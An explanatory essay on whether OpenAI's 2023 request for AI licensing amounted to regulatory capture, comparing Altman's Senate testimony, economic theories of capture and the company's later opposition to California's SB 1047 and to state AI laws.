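# AI companies' opposition to binding regulation after 2023 and the charge of regulatory capture

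## The 2023 request for licenses and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the use of industry influence to make regulation, or its absence, serve private interests at the public's expense. In May 2023 critics accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of this after its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licenses for the most powerful AI models. Companies rarely ask for a regulator, and the critics argued that OpenAI did so because the rules would cost its smaller competitors much more than they would cost OpenAI.

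Some of what OpenAI did next fits that explanation badly. In 2024 it opposed a California safety bill. In 2025 it asked for federal law to override state AI laws, and Altman told the Senate that government approval of models would be "disastrous". In September 2026 the company asked Congress for mandatory rules. A company that wants rules to keep out competitors has little reason to fight them when a legislature offers them, unless it wanted different rules, never wanted strict ones, or changed its mind. Choosing among those explanations starts with what Altman asked for in 2023, which was less definite than it is in most retellings.

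### What Altman asked for

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, called OpenAI the clear market leader as of mid-2023, followed by Google's DeepMind unit and the startup Anthropic. These companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Behind them was a crowded field that included many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most people in 2023 called such models "open source".

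On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a well-known critic of current AI, sat beside him. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before. The hearing was friendly, and Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

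*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records how the request grew over the morning. In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Marcus was the first to propose a new agency, which he wanted at cabinet level. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power and asked Altman whether his tools should need a license. Altman said they should, and added that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham also wanted the agency to be able to revoke the license, and Altman agreed: "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do."

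When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman proposed three. He would form an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the license. He would write safety standards for dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of the company and the agency.

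Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models need a license was by the amount of computation that goes into them, though he preferred to decide by what a model can do. Altman had asked to answer later in writing, but when Ossoff pressed him for examples, he offered a model that can influence people's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and not for "what these models are capable of today."

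Those answers are hard to reconcile. Marcus had already told the senators about research in which opinionated language models changed their users' views, so a persuasion threshold, read plainly, would have covered products already on the market. It is unfair to hold a witness to an improvised example, but the capture charge depends heavily on where the threshold is set. A threshold that only the next models from three or four companies would cross poses no threat to a startup, but a low one would also cover startups and volunteer projects.

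The written version of Altman's testimony was milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", together with incentives for compliance. Registration ordinarily means that a developer notifies the government without needing anyone's permission. Altman did ask for internal and external testing before release and for publication of the results. But he did not name a new American agency or any power to revoke licenses or registrations, and he left the standards to "multi-stakeholder processes" with input from many experts and organizations.

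So there were two requests. The stronger one became famous, and it consisted partly of senators' suggestions that Altman accepted. This is some evidence against the idea that the company arrived in Washington with a finished plan for a licensing agency. It does not show whether Altman meant what he said, but Marcus, a critic of the company who was sitting beside him, remarked that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was very apparent in person.

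### The charge as critics made it in 2023

The risk of capture came up at the hearing. Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, and Altman named a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He wanted to leave room for startups and open-source projects but added, "We still need them to comply with things." Marcus used the term "regulatory capture" and described a regime in which "nothing really happens, we just keep out the little players".

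The economist Joshua Gans explained the mechanism a day later, writing that a license requirement looked like "a good way to dig and fill a moat with crocodiles". A startup that must obtain a license faces delay and risk before it has a customer, and it must satisfy criteria that the established companies helped to write, so investors pay less for a share in it. Startups that succeed anyway can either go through licensing or sell themselves to a company that already holds a license, at a price that favors the buyer. Gans compared the result to biotechnology, where small firms develop drugs and large pharmaceutical companies absorb them.

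In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or any real protection from new entrants. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* compared the memo with Altman's testimony and read him as asking Congress for a barrier that "protects his company from open source upstarts". On this moat reading of the 2023 request, OpenAI asked for licensing because costly rules would keep competitors out.

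People who ran or financed those competitors agreed. The Verge collected reactions in the week of the hearing. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, compared the idea to licensing people to write code and said it would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Emad Mostaque of Stability AI said, "Regulation invariably favours incumbents and can stifle innovation." In September the venture capitalist Bill Gurley led an audience in shouting that regulation is the friend of the incumbent, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. Gurley accused the leading companies of talking down open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". The investor Marc Andreessen had warned in June of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October Andrew Ng, who once taught Altman at Stanford, said that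 some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Most of these men had a financial interest in opposing a license requirement. Mollman pointed this out about the investors, and it holds for Delangue and Mostaque as well. Their interest is a reason to check their argument, which has a gap. Vipra and Korinek thought the Google memo was wrong about the frontier, where the cost of training and the scarcity of computing power, data and talent already kept most entrants out. If they were right, OpenAI hardly needed a license requirement to stop a startup from building the next GPT-4, its best model at the time. The danger to its business came from cheaper models that were good enough for most customers but fell below the threshold Altman described. The claim that licenses would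 protect OpenAI from competition therefore holds only if the threshold was low or fell over time, or if open models improved until they crossed it, which was reasonable to expect in 2023. Vipra and Korinek themselves listed strategic lobbying among the ways a leading company might deter entrants.

OpenAI repeated its assurance later in May, when Altman and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took this as an admission, arguing in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023) that a company that reserves regulation for future systems is asking governments to leave its present products alone. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Verge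 that licenses could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" for companies that never face liability when their systems go wrong.

Gans and Delangue accused OpenAI of seeking a moat, which requires burdensome rules. Bryson and Myers West instead accused it of asking for rules in order to steer, soften or delay them. On this shaping reading, OpenAI wanted rules that would not be burdensome. Both accusations were called regulatory capture, and Marcus combined them in one sentence. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Delangue's company, Hugging Face, could however see merit in licenses above some threshold, though perhaps for individual developers rather than companies.

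Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in closing that many industries tell the Senate "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule. He sensed that these witnesses were different.

### Kinds of regulation

Whether Blumenthal was right depends a good deal on which rules he meant. All the kinds described here can be binding regulation, meaning rules backed by legal penalties, unlike voluntary commitments or testing agreements. A company can favor one kind and oppose another without contradicting itself.

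Under licensing, a company needs a permit to develop or release certain models, and the government can withdraw that permit. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a "licensing regime" for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*.

Prior approval means that the government must sign off on each model before release. Marcus asked for this when he proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. A license, by contrast, could let a company release models without separate approval for each. Speakers at the 2023 hearing did not clearly separate the two ideas. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Graham's licensing plan would allow only AI programs with the agency's certificate to operate, which is close to prior approval. Altman's tests before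 deployment were also close to it, although he did not say whether an official or an outside auditor would decide that a model had passed. Welch compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, saying that nobody should build either without a license and independent testing, and Altman called this "a great analogy".

This is why Altman's May 2025 testimony drew attention. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted his earlier endorsement of licenses with his new view that prior government approval would be "disastrous". He held to the new view a year later, when Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026) reported that he urged lawmakers to reject approvals before release and fund testing at the Commerce Department instead. This position is hard to reconcile with requiring a license to release models, unless the 2023 proposal was only for systems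 that did not yet exist.

A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but gives no official the power to block a release. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main example. It also protects whistleblowers and sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* noted. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add to the law, Fortune (2026) reported.

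Under a liability system, a developer doesn't need permission in advance but pays if its product does harm. Hawley preferred this in 2023 because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He proposed a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies. Gans also leaned toward liability, combined with registration. But legislatures can reduce liability, and OpenAI later supported a state bill to limit it for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

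Actual bills combine different kinds of regulation. California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in August 2024, combined security requirements with legal liability. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would hold large laboratories only to what "they've already committed to doing" (quoted in PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*).

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. It can replace fifty state standards with one national standard, or remove state rules without replacing them. OpenAI asked for preemption in March 2025, when, as The Verge Today observed, there were effectively no federal AI laws to replace state rules.

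The September 2026 request does not fit clearly into any of these categories. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that these included compulsory evaluation "gates" before deployment. Such a gate is a form of prior approval if a government official decides whether a model passes, but a testing requirement if the company or its auditor decides.

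| Date | Event | Kind of rule at issue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency, tests before deployment and independent audits | Licensing, with elements of prior approval | Hendrix |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposes California's SB 1047 | Safety requirements and liability | PYMNTS |
| March 2025 | OpenAI asks for federal law to override state AI laws | Preemption | The Verge Today |
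| May 8, 2025 | Altman tells the Senate that government approval of models would be "disastrous" | Prior approval | Tech Brew |
| June 2026 | Altman urges Congress to reject approvals before release and to fund federal testing | Prior approval | Stanciuc |
| September 9, 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory, capability-based national rules | Binding regulation, form still open | Lehane |

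## What the charge predicts about later conduct

Critics in 2023 used "regulatory capture" for two accusations that predict different conduct. A company that wants rules to block its competitors should welcome strict ones, while one that wants to escape strict rules should resist them whenever a legislature proposes them. Many scholars would call the second capture too if the resistance succeeded. OpenAI's later opposition to regulation may therefore count against the first accusation and in favor of the second.

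### Two meanings of capture

The older meaning comes from *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run "primarily for its benefit". Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

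Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry rather than just cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies, which then share it. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost the public about $5 billion a year, although he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Occupational licenses were an especially effective barrier, because anyone who worked without one committed a crime. Gans and Delangue were applying this theory when they objected to Altman's proposal in 2023.

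Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained state licensing earlier, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He also observed that small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market, so rules often favor them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. An incumbent that asks for a licensing requirement therefore cannot count on getting the version it wants, because a legislature may well exempt the small competitors the requirement was supposed to burden.

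The theory is weakest at explaining how regulation begins. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in ProMarket (2021) that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation and start to shape it once it exists. American companies fought consumer protection laws in the early twentieth century, New Deal labor laws in the 1930s and social regulation in the 1970s. If Peltzman is right, a company's opposition to the first AI safety laws is normal, and the 2023 request for licenses is the exception that needs explaining.

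Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, defined capture more broadly, as any process that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Their definition does not mention barriers to entry. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they used the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure to avoid, weaken or abolish rules, and thought it was probably much more common today than the kind Stigler described. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of influence through revolving doors between industry and government, selective information and coercive pressure. A company can use each of these to weaken a rule as well as to obtain one.

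In the same book, the judge Richard Posner rejected the wider use of "capture". He argued that the term was no longer useful because companies now mostly try to cut the cost of complying with regulation and seldom try to use it against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agreed that companies' aims had changed but kept the term. They also distinguished strong capture, where industry influence makes a rule worse than no rule, from weak capture, where the rule serves the public less well than it could but is worth having. By that standard, a license that favored OpenAI could still have been worth adopting if its safety benefits were large enough.

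*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observed that most commentators on AI use the older meaning of capture, in which established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, to block new entrants. The paper defined capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad policy that companies did nothing to cause does not qualify, and neither does failed lobbying. Under this definition, Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency was at most an attempt at capture, because Congress did not create one.

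Wei and colleagues also asked experts about their fears in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts worked on AI policy in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three mentioned effects on competition. Most also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured.

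Seventeen interviews, some arranged through personal referrals, cannot establish what experts in general believed. They still have some value because they took place before OpenAI opposed SB 1047 or asked Congress to override state laws, so the experts were not fitting a theory to conduct they had already seen. They mostly expected corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, while public debate was still about whether regulation would shield incumbents from competition.

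More recent research on AI has also used the broad meaning of capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent justifications were all arguments against regulation: that it stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires regulatory restraint. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that the count does not measure how much capture there is, and many of the instances would count as ordinary lobbying under Stigler's narrower meaning.

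### When a costly rule pays

Economists call the mechanism behind the older charge "raising rivals' costs." A rule that costs an established company money can still increase its profit, but only if the rule hurts competitors more. The company must then win enough of their customers, or raise its prices enough, to more than cover its own cost of compliance.

Whether a licensing requirement benefits a large AI company depends on who has to comply. Suppose a license costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue pays 2 percent of it, while a startup with $40 million pays half and may have to close. If ten such startups close and their customers bring the large company more than $20 million a year in extra profit, the company gains more than it pays for the license. If the law instead exempts every company with less than $100 million in revenue, the startups pay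 nothing and stay in business, while the large company still pays $20 million and is worse off.

Real rules can hurt small companies more than large ones even when they serve a good purpose. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business.

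It does not follow that large companies wanted those rules in order to harm small ones. Carpenter and Moss criticized economists for inferring purpose from effect. One of their examples was W. Kip Viscusi's work on workplace limits on cotton dust. Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and concluded that they presumably valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that inertia, broad public support, or the general difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

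R Street, a free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI through the economist Bruce Yandle's model of "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups gained from bans on selling alcohol. Baptists made the moral case for the bans, and bootleggers sold alcohol illegally. R Street cast AI safety advocates, many of whom it considered sincere, as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It suggested that those companies may want to get ahead of harsher regulation or to burden their competitors. R Street thought the second motive was probably stronger because competition was so intense, with quality-adjusted prices for generative models down by about 80 percent since 2023. If that is right, OpenAI should have wanted burdensome rules more after 2023. R Street favors private governance over public regulation, and its argument shows that the incentive exists but not that OpenAI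 acted on it.

Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argued that safety rules for AI are unusually prone to capture because the technology is complicated, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power. The complexity forces legislators to rely on the companies for information, which lets the companies influence where thresholds lie and what counts as a safe model. The high stakes make the public willing to accept strict measures. Metcalf warned that captured safety rules could entrench the leading companies and create unjust barriers for smaller developers.

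Nolan McCarty's work, which Moss and Carpenter summarized, shows that a regulator in a complex field may appear to favor industry while honestly pursuing the public interest, simply because only the industry has the information the regulator needs. Rules that suit OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had captured the regulator.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave little support to the idea that AI companies were seeking regulation to keep out competitors. An executive at an American think tank said this was not yet a goal because developers still had to turn their models into successful businesses. That reason weakens as the companies earn more. An economist at another think tank said regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Vipra and Korinek had made a similar argument about frontier models.

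A former congressional staffer described a more modest version of the strategy. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. The same motive would lead such a company to support a rule close to its own practice and oppose a stricter one.

### Four readings of the 2023 request

On the moat reading, the 2023 request was a strategy to keep competitors out, and on the shaping reading it was a strategy to keep the rules light. Two other readings involve no strategy. On the opportunist reading, OpenAI has no fixed plan and says what suits its audience and its business at the time. On the sincere reading, it meant the request, and its later opposition reflects objections to particular rules or a real change of mind.

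The shaping reading has a well-known precedent. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to grow more sympathetic to the railroads as it aged and to protect them from hostile legislation. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss noted that it is only evidence of what one interested lawyer predicted, not of what the commission did. The letter does show that a company can have a reason to want a regulator without wanting strict regulation, though nobody has produced a comparable letter from OpenAI.

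The opportunist and shaping readings are easy to confuse because under both, a company may praise regulation one year and fight it the next. A company that is shaping the rules consistently aims to keep them light, and asks for regulation when that helps it avoid something worse. An opportunist, with no such steady aim, might endorse a strict license in front of worried senators even if nothing worse was likely, because agreeing was pleasant and had no downside. Altman's request grew during the 2023 hearing as he accepted senators' suggestions, which fits the opportunist reading fairly well but also fits a sincere witness who had not worked out the details.

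On the sincere reading, OpenAI may still oppose a bill, since a company can want a federal license for future systems and think that a particular state law is badly drafted. But this reading predicts nothing if it fits every refusal. A sincere company should say which provisions it objects to and what it would accept instead, and the replacement should be about as demanding as the regulation it originally requested. If it has changed its mind, it should be able to explain why.

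A real company may not fit one reading, since its chief executive can be sincere while its lobbyists work to soften every bill. One think tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some people in industry may truly support regulation, but that others with more selfish goals can co-opt their positions, by accident or on purpose. It is still useful to treat the readings as separate hypotheses because they predict different conduct, set out here for five kinds of event.

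| Event | Moat reading | Shaping reading | Opportunist reading | Sincere reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A costly bill that binds only large developers | Support if the bill will come to burden rivals more than OpenAI; otherwise oppose | Oppose, or seek amendments that weaken it | Oppose if the cost is close and opposition is cheap | Support, or oppose specific provisions and offer an equally demanding alternative |
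| Prior approval of each model | Support if it also delays rivals | Accept as a distant idea; oppose as a real proposal | Endorse before a worried audience; reject before a skeptical one | Support for the most capable systems, or explain the change of mind |
| Preemption without replacement rules | Oppose if the state laws burden rivals | Support | Support while the federal government dislikes regulation | Oppose, or insist on federal rules to take the place of state laws |
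| A light transparency law | Little interest, because it keeps nobody out | Support, especially as a substitute for stricter rules | Support once it is popular or likely to pass | Support as a first step and keep asking for more |
| A change of political climate | Little change; the position follows competition | Ask for rules when strict ones seem likely; stop asking when the danger passes | Change with the climate | Little change without new evidence about AI |

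The moat predictions depend heavily on which companies a rule covers. If state laws burden small developers, a company that wants barriers to entry should not ask Congress to preempt those laws without replacing them. But if the laws bind only the largest developers, preemption relieves OpenAI of a cost that its smaller competitors never had, and a company looking for a moat could reasonably ask for it.

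Support for a transparency law is the weakest evidence of a company's motive, because the shaping, opportunist and sincere readings all predict it. The company's next steps are better evidence. A sincere company that had asked for licenses and audits should treat the law as incomplete, while a company that was shaping the rules should call it sufficient and cite it as a reason to reject anything stricter.

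Changes in political climate are hard to interpret, as Peltzman's account in ProMarket shows. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to deregulate trucks and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, demanded that the administration drop it because lobbying by truckers and their union had frightened members of Congress. As president four years later, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and by about 1980 Congress had enacted all of it. Peltzman explained the reversal as "same man, different times", since the railroads' losses and rising inflation had made the old arrangement too hard to defend.

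A company can reverse its position for similar reasons. Peltzman concluded that once existing policy becomes politically untenable, major change can come whether or not the industry wants it. Any company then has reason to help write the rules, whatever its motives. Support for regulation therefore reveals more about a company when regulation looks unlikely than when it looks inevitable. Likewise, opposition reveals more when the public strongly favors a bill, because opposing it then hurts the company.

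### How much a piece of conduct proves

Carpenter and Moss complained that students of regulation often mistake a plausible story for proof. If neighbors hear a father and son arguing a few days before someone murders the father, the argument is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him. Similarly, OpenAI's opposition to a bill is compatible with the shaping reading, but this means little because nearly any conduct might be. Conduct is evidence for a reading only if it was more likely under that reading than under the others.

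In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and, according to Moss and Carpenter, found no sign of improper influence. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the refusal. A commission serving the public would probably have made the same decision as one serving the stations, so we can't tell from the decision which of them the commission served.

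Probability theory gives an exact form to this idea. Start with a probability for each reading, and multiply it by the chance that OpenAI would have acted as it did if that reading were true. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products:

new probability of a reading = (starting probability × chance of the conduct under that reading) ÷ (sum of the same products for all readings)

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Each reading starts with a probability of 25 percent, and the conduct is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. The last column repeats the calculation with the probability of opposition under the moat reading raised from 0.2 to 0.6.

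| Reading | Starting probability | Chance of opposing SB 1047 | Product | New probability | New probability if the moat figure is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10% | 25% |
| Shaping | 25% | 0.8 | 0.20 | 40% | 33% |
| Opportunist | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 30% | 25% |
| Sincere | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 20% | 17% |

With the first set of numbers, OpenAI's opposition lowers the probability of the moat reading from 25 to 10 percent and raises that of the shaping reading to 40 percent. These changes depend only on the ratios between the chances of opposition on each reading. Opposition was four times as likely on the shaping reading as on the moat reading, so a reader who began by thinking the two equally probable should now think the shaping reading four times as probable. If the chance of opposition on the moat reading is instead 0.6, the probability of that reading stays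 at 25 percent, and OpenAI's opposition to the bill is no evidence against it.

Repeating the calculation for later episodes is valid only if each decision is independent of the earlier ones. If OpenAI opposed a second, similar bill, the same four chances would lower the moat reading from 10 percent to about 3 and raise the shaping reading from 40 percent to about 53. But if both decisions came from one settled policy against state regulation, the second would add little, since anyone who knew about the policy would have expected it. Public statements may also add little, since Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Private lobbying, and positions that put a company at a disadvantage, are better evidence of which reading is right than testimony is. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong,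 argues that people who distrust companies asking for regulation should be just as skeptical of companies arguing against it, since both may have a commercial motive.

The dispute about the moat reading depends on how likely a company seeking a moat would have been to oppose that particular bill. There is a fair case that opposition was unlikely, even though the bill was aimed at large developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms, which may be unable to comply. He expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A patient incumbent might accept some costs now in exchange for a barrier later. Ball also pointed out that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them or guarantee that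 safeguards stay in place once others hold the weights. Rules requiring either would burden even a large open-weight competitor more than they would burden OpenAI, which could comply by controlling access to its models.

The first reason for a higher figure is that OpenAI would have faced compliance costs immediately, while most of the startups that worried it would have been exempt for years, perhaps permanently, because a legislature can raise the threshold before they reach it. Stigler's observation that politics tends to favor small firms makes that quite likely. A company seeking protection from competitors might also have opposed a state bill because it hoped for a federal license on better terms. Readers can check this last possibility against what OpenAI later asked Congress for.

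## OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047

On August 21, 2024, a week before the final votes in Sacramento, OpenAI told State Senator Scott Wiener in a letter that it opposed his bill, SB 1047. Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced it in February with the backing of three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and face lawsuits if they did not. Some of the bill's supporters took OpenAI's opposition as proof that the charge of regulatory capture was wrong. Whether they were right depends on whom the bill would have burdened and how heavily.

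### What the bill required

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations, costing more than $100 million at market prices. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing an earlier draft in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, thought GPT-4 fell below the computing threshold and GPT-5 would probably exceed it. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

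The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

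SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under their control, and write a safety plan with testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown. They would have to publish a redacted version of the plan. Before release, the bill required them to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

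SB 1047 would have let employees take their concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and barred companies from forbidding or punishing this. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), existing law mainly protected people who reported violations of state law. The bill would also have protected someone who reported a dangerous model when the company had broken no law. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Markup that company policy already protected employees' right to raise issues.

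The attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. These penalties applied to any violation that caused death, injury or harm to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if the damage was less than $500 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and a court order against the company.

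SB 1047 would have required the tests and audits that Altman had requested in 2023, but developers would not have needed a license or an official's approval for a model. They would have judged their own test results and could have been held legally liable if they did so carelessly. The bill thus required less government approval than Altman had proposed, but it added legal liability, which he had not proposed.

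### The August amendments

Wiener had already made concessions by the time OpenAI wrote to him. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, lists the changes. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its most important tasks to an existing agency that a nine-member board would oversee. They removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm and instead owed "reasonable care", the most common standard in American injury law. The attorney general could now seek financial penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat, and no longer for unsafe practices alone. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning became permanent. One change made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and audit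 reports, which they would earlier have sent only to the new division.

The journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had asked for the change to penalties and got most of what it wanted. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Lovely suspected that the change weakened the bill less than it seemed to, because company lawyers would insist on compliance anyway. Samuel Hammond, a think tank fellow who had opposed SB 1047, now called it "a very reasonable bill". But Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the division still existed "in all but name" and that courts would decide after the fact what counted as reasonable care.

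LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, dates the amended text to August 19 and further amendments to August 22. OpenAI's letter, sent between those dates, mentioned the board and the attorney general but not the abolished division, so OpenAI was almost certainly objecting to the softened bill.

### OpenAI's letter and the replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. The company mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI (2024) wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks concern national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them, and that states competing for the same few experts would weaken everyone's defenses. It said that a single federal framework, rather than a "patchwork of state laws", would help the United States keep its lead over China. The company also warned that SB 1047 would slow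 innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It supported the bill's aim of safe development and was willing to see states legislate on narrower problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, as OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but never identified a duty that was too heavy or badly drafted. Wiener went too far when he added that the company had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". OpenAI made no such acknowledgment in its letter, which supported only "the intent behind some of" the bill's provisions.

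Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would. He said California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had accepted OpenAI's argument. A clause in SB 1047 made it give way to any federal law that preempted it, so OpenAI could have supported the bill as a stopgap while it kept asking Congress for something better.

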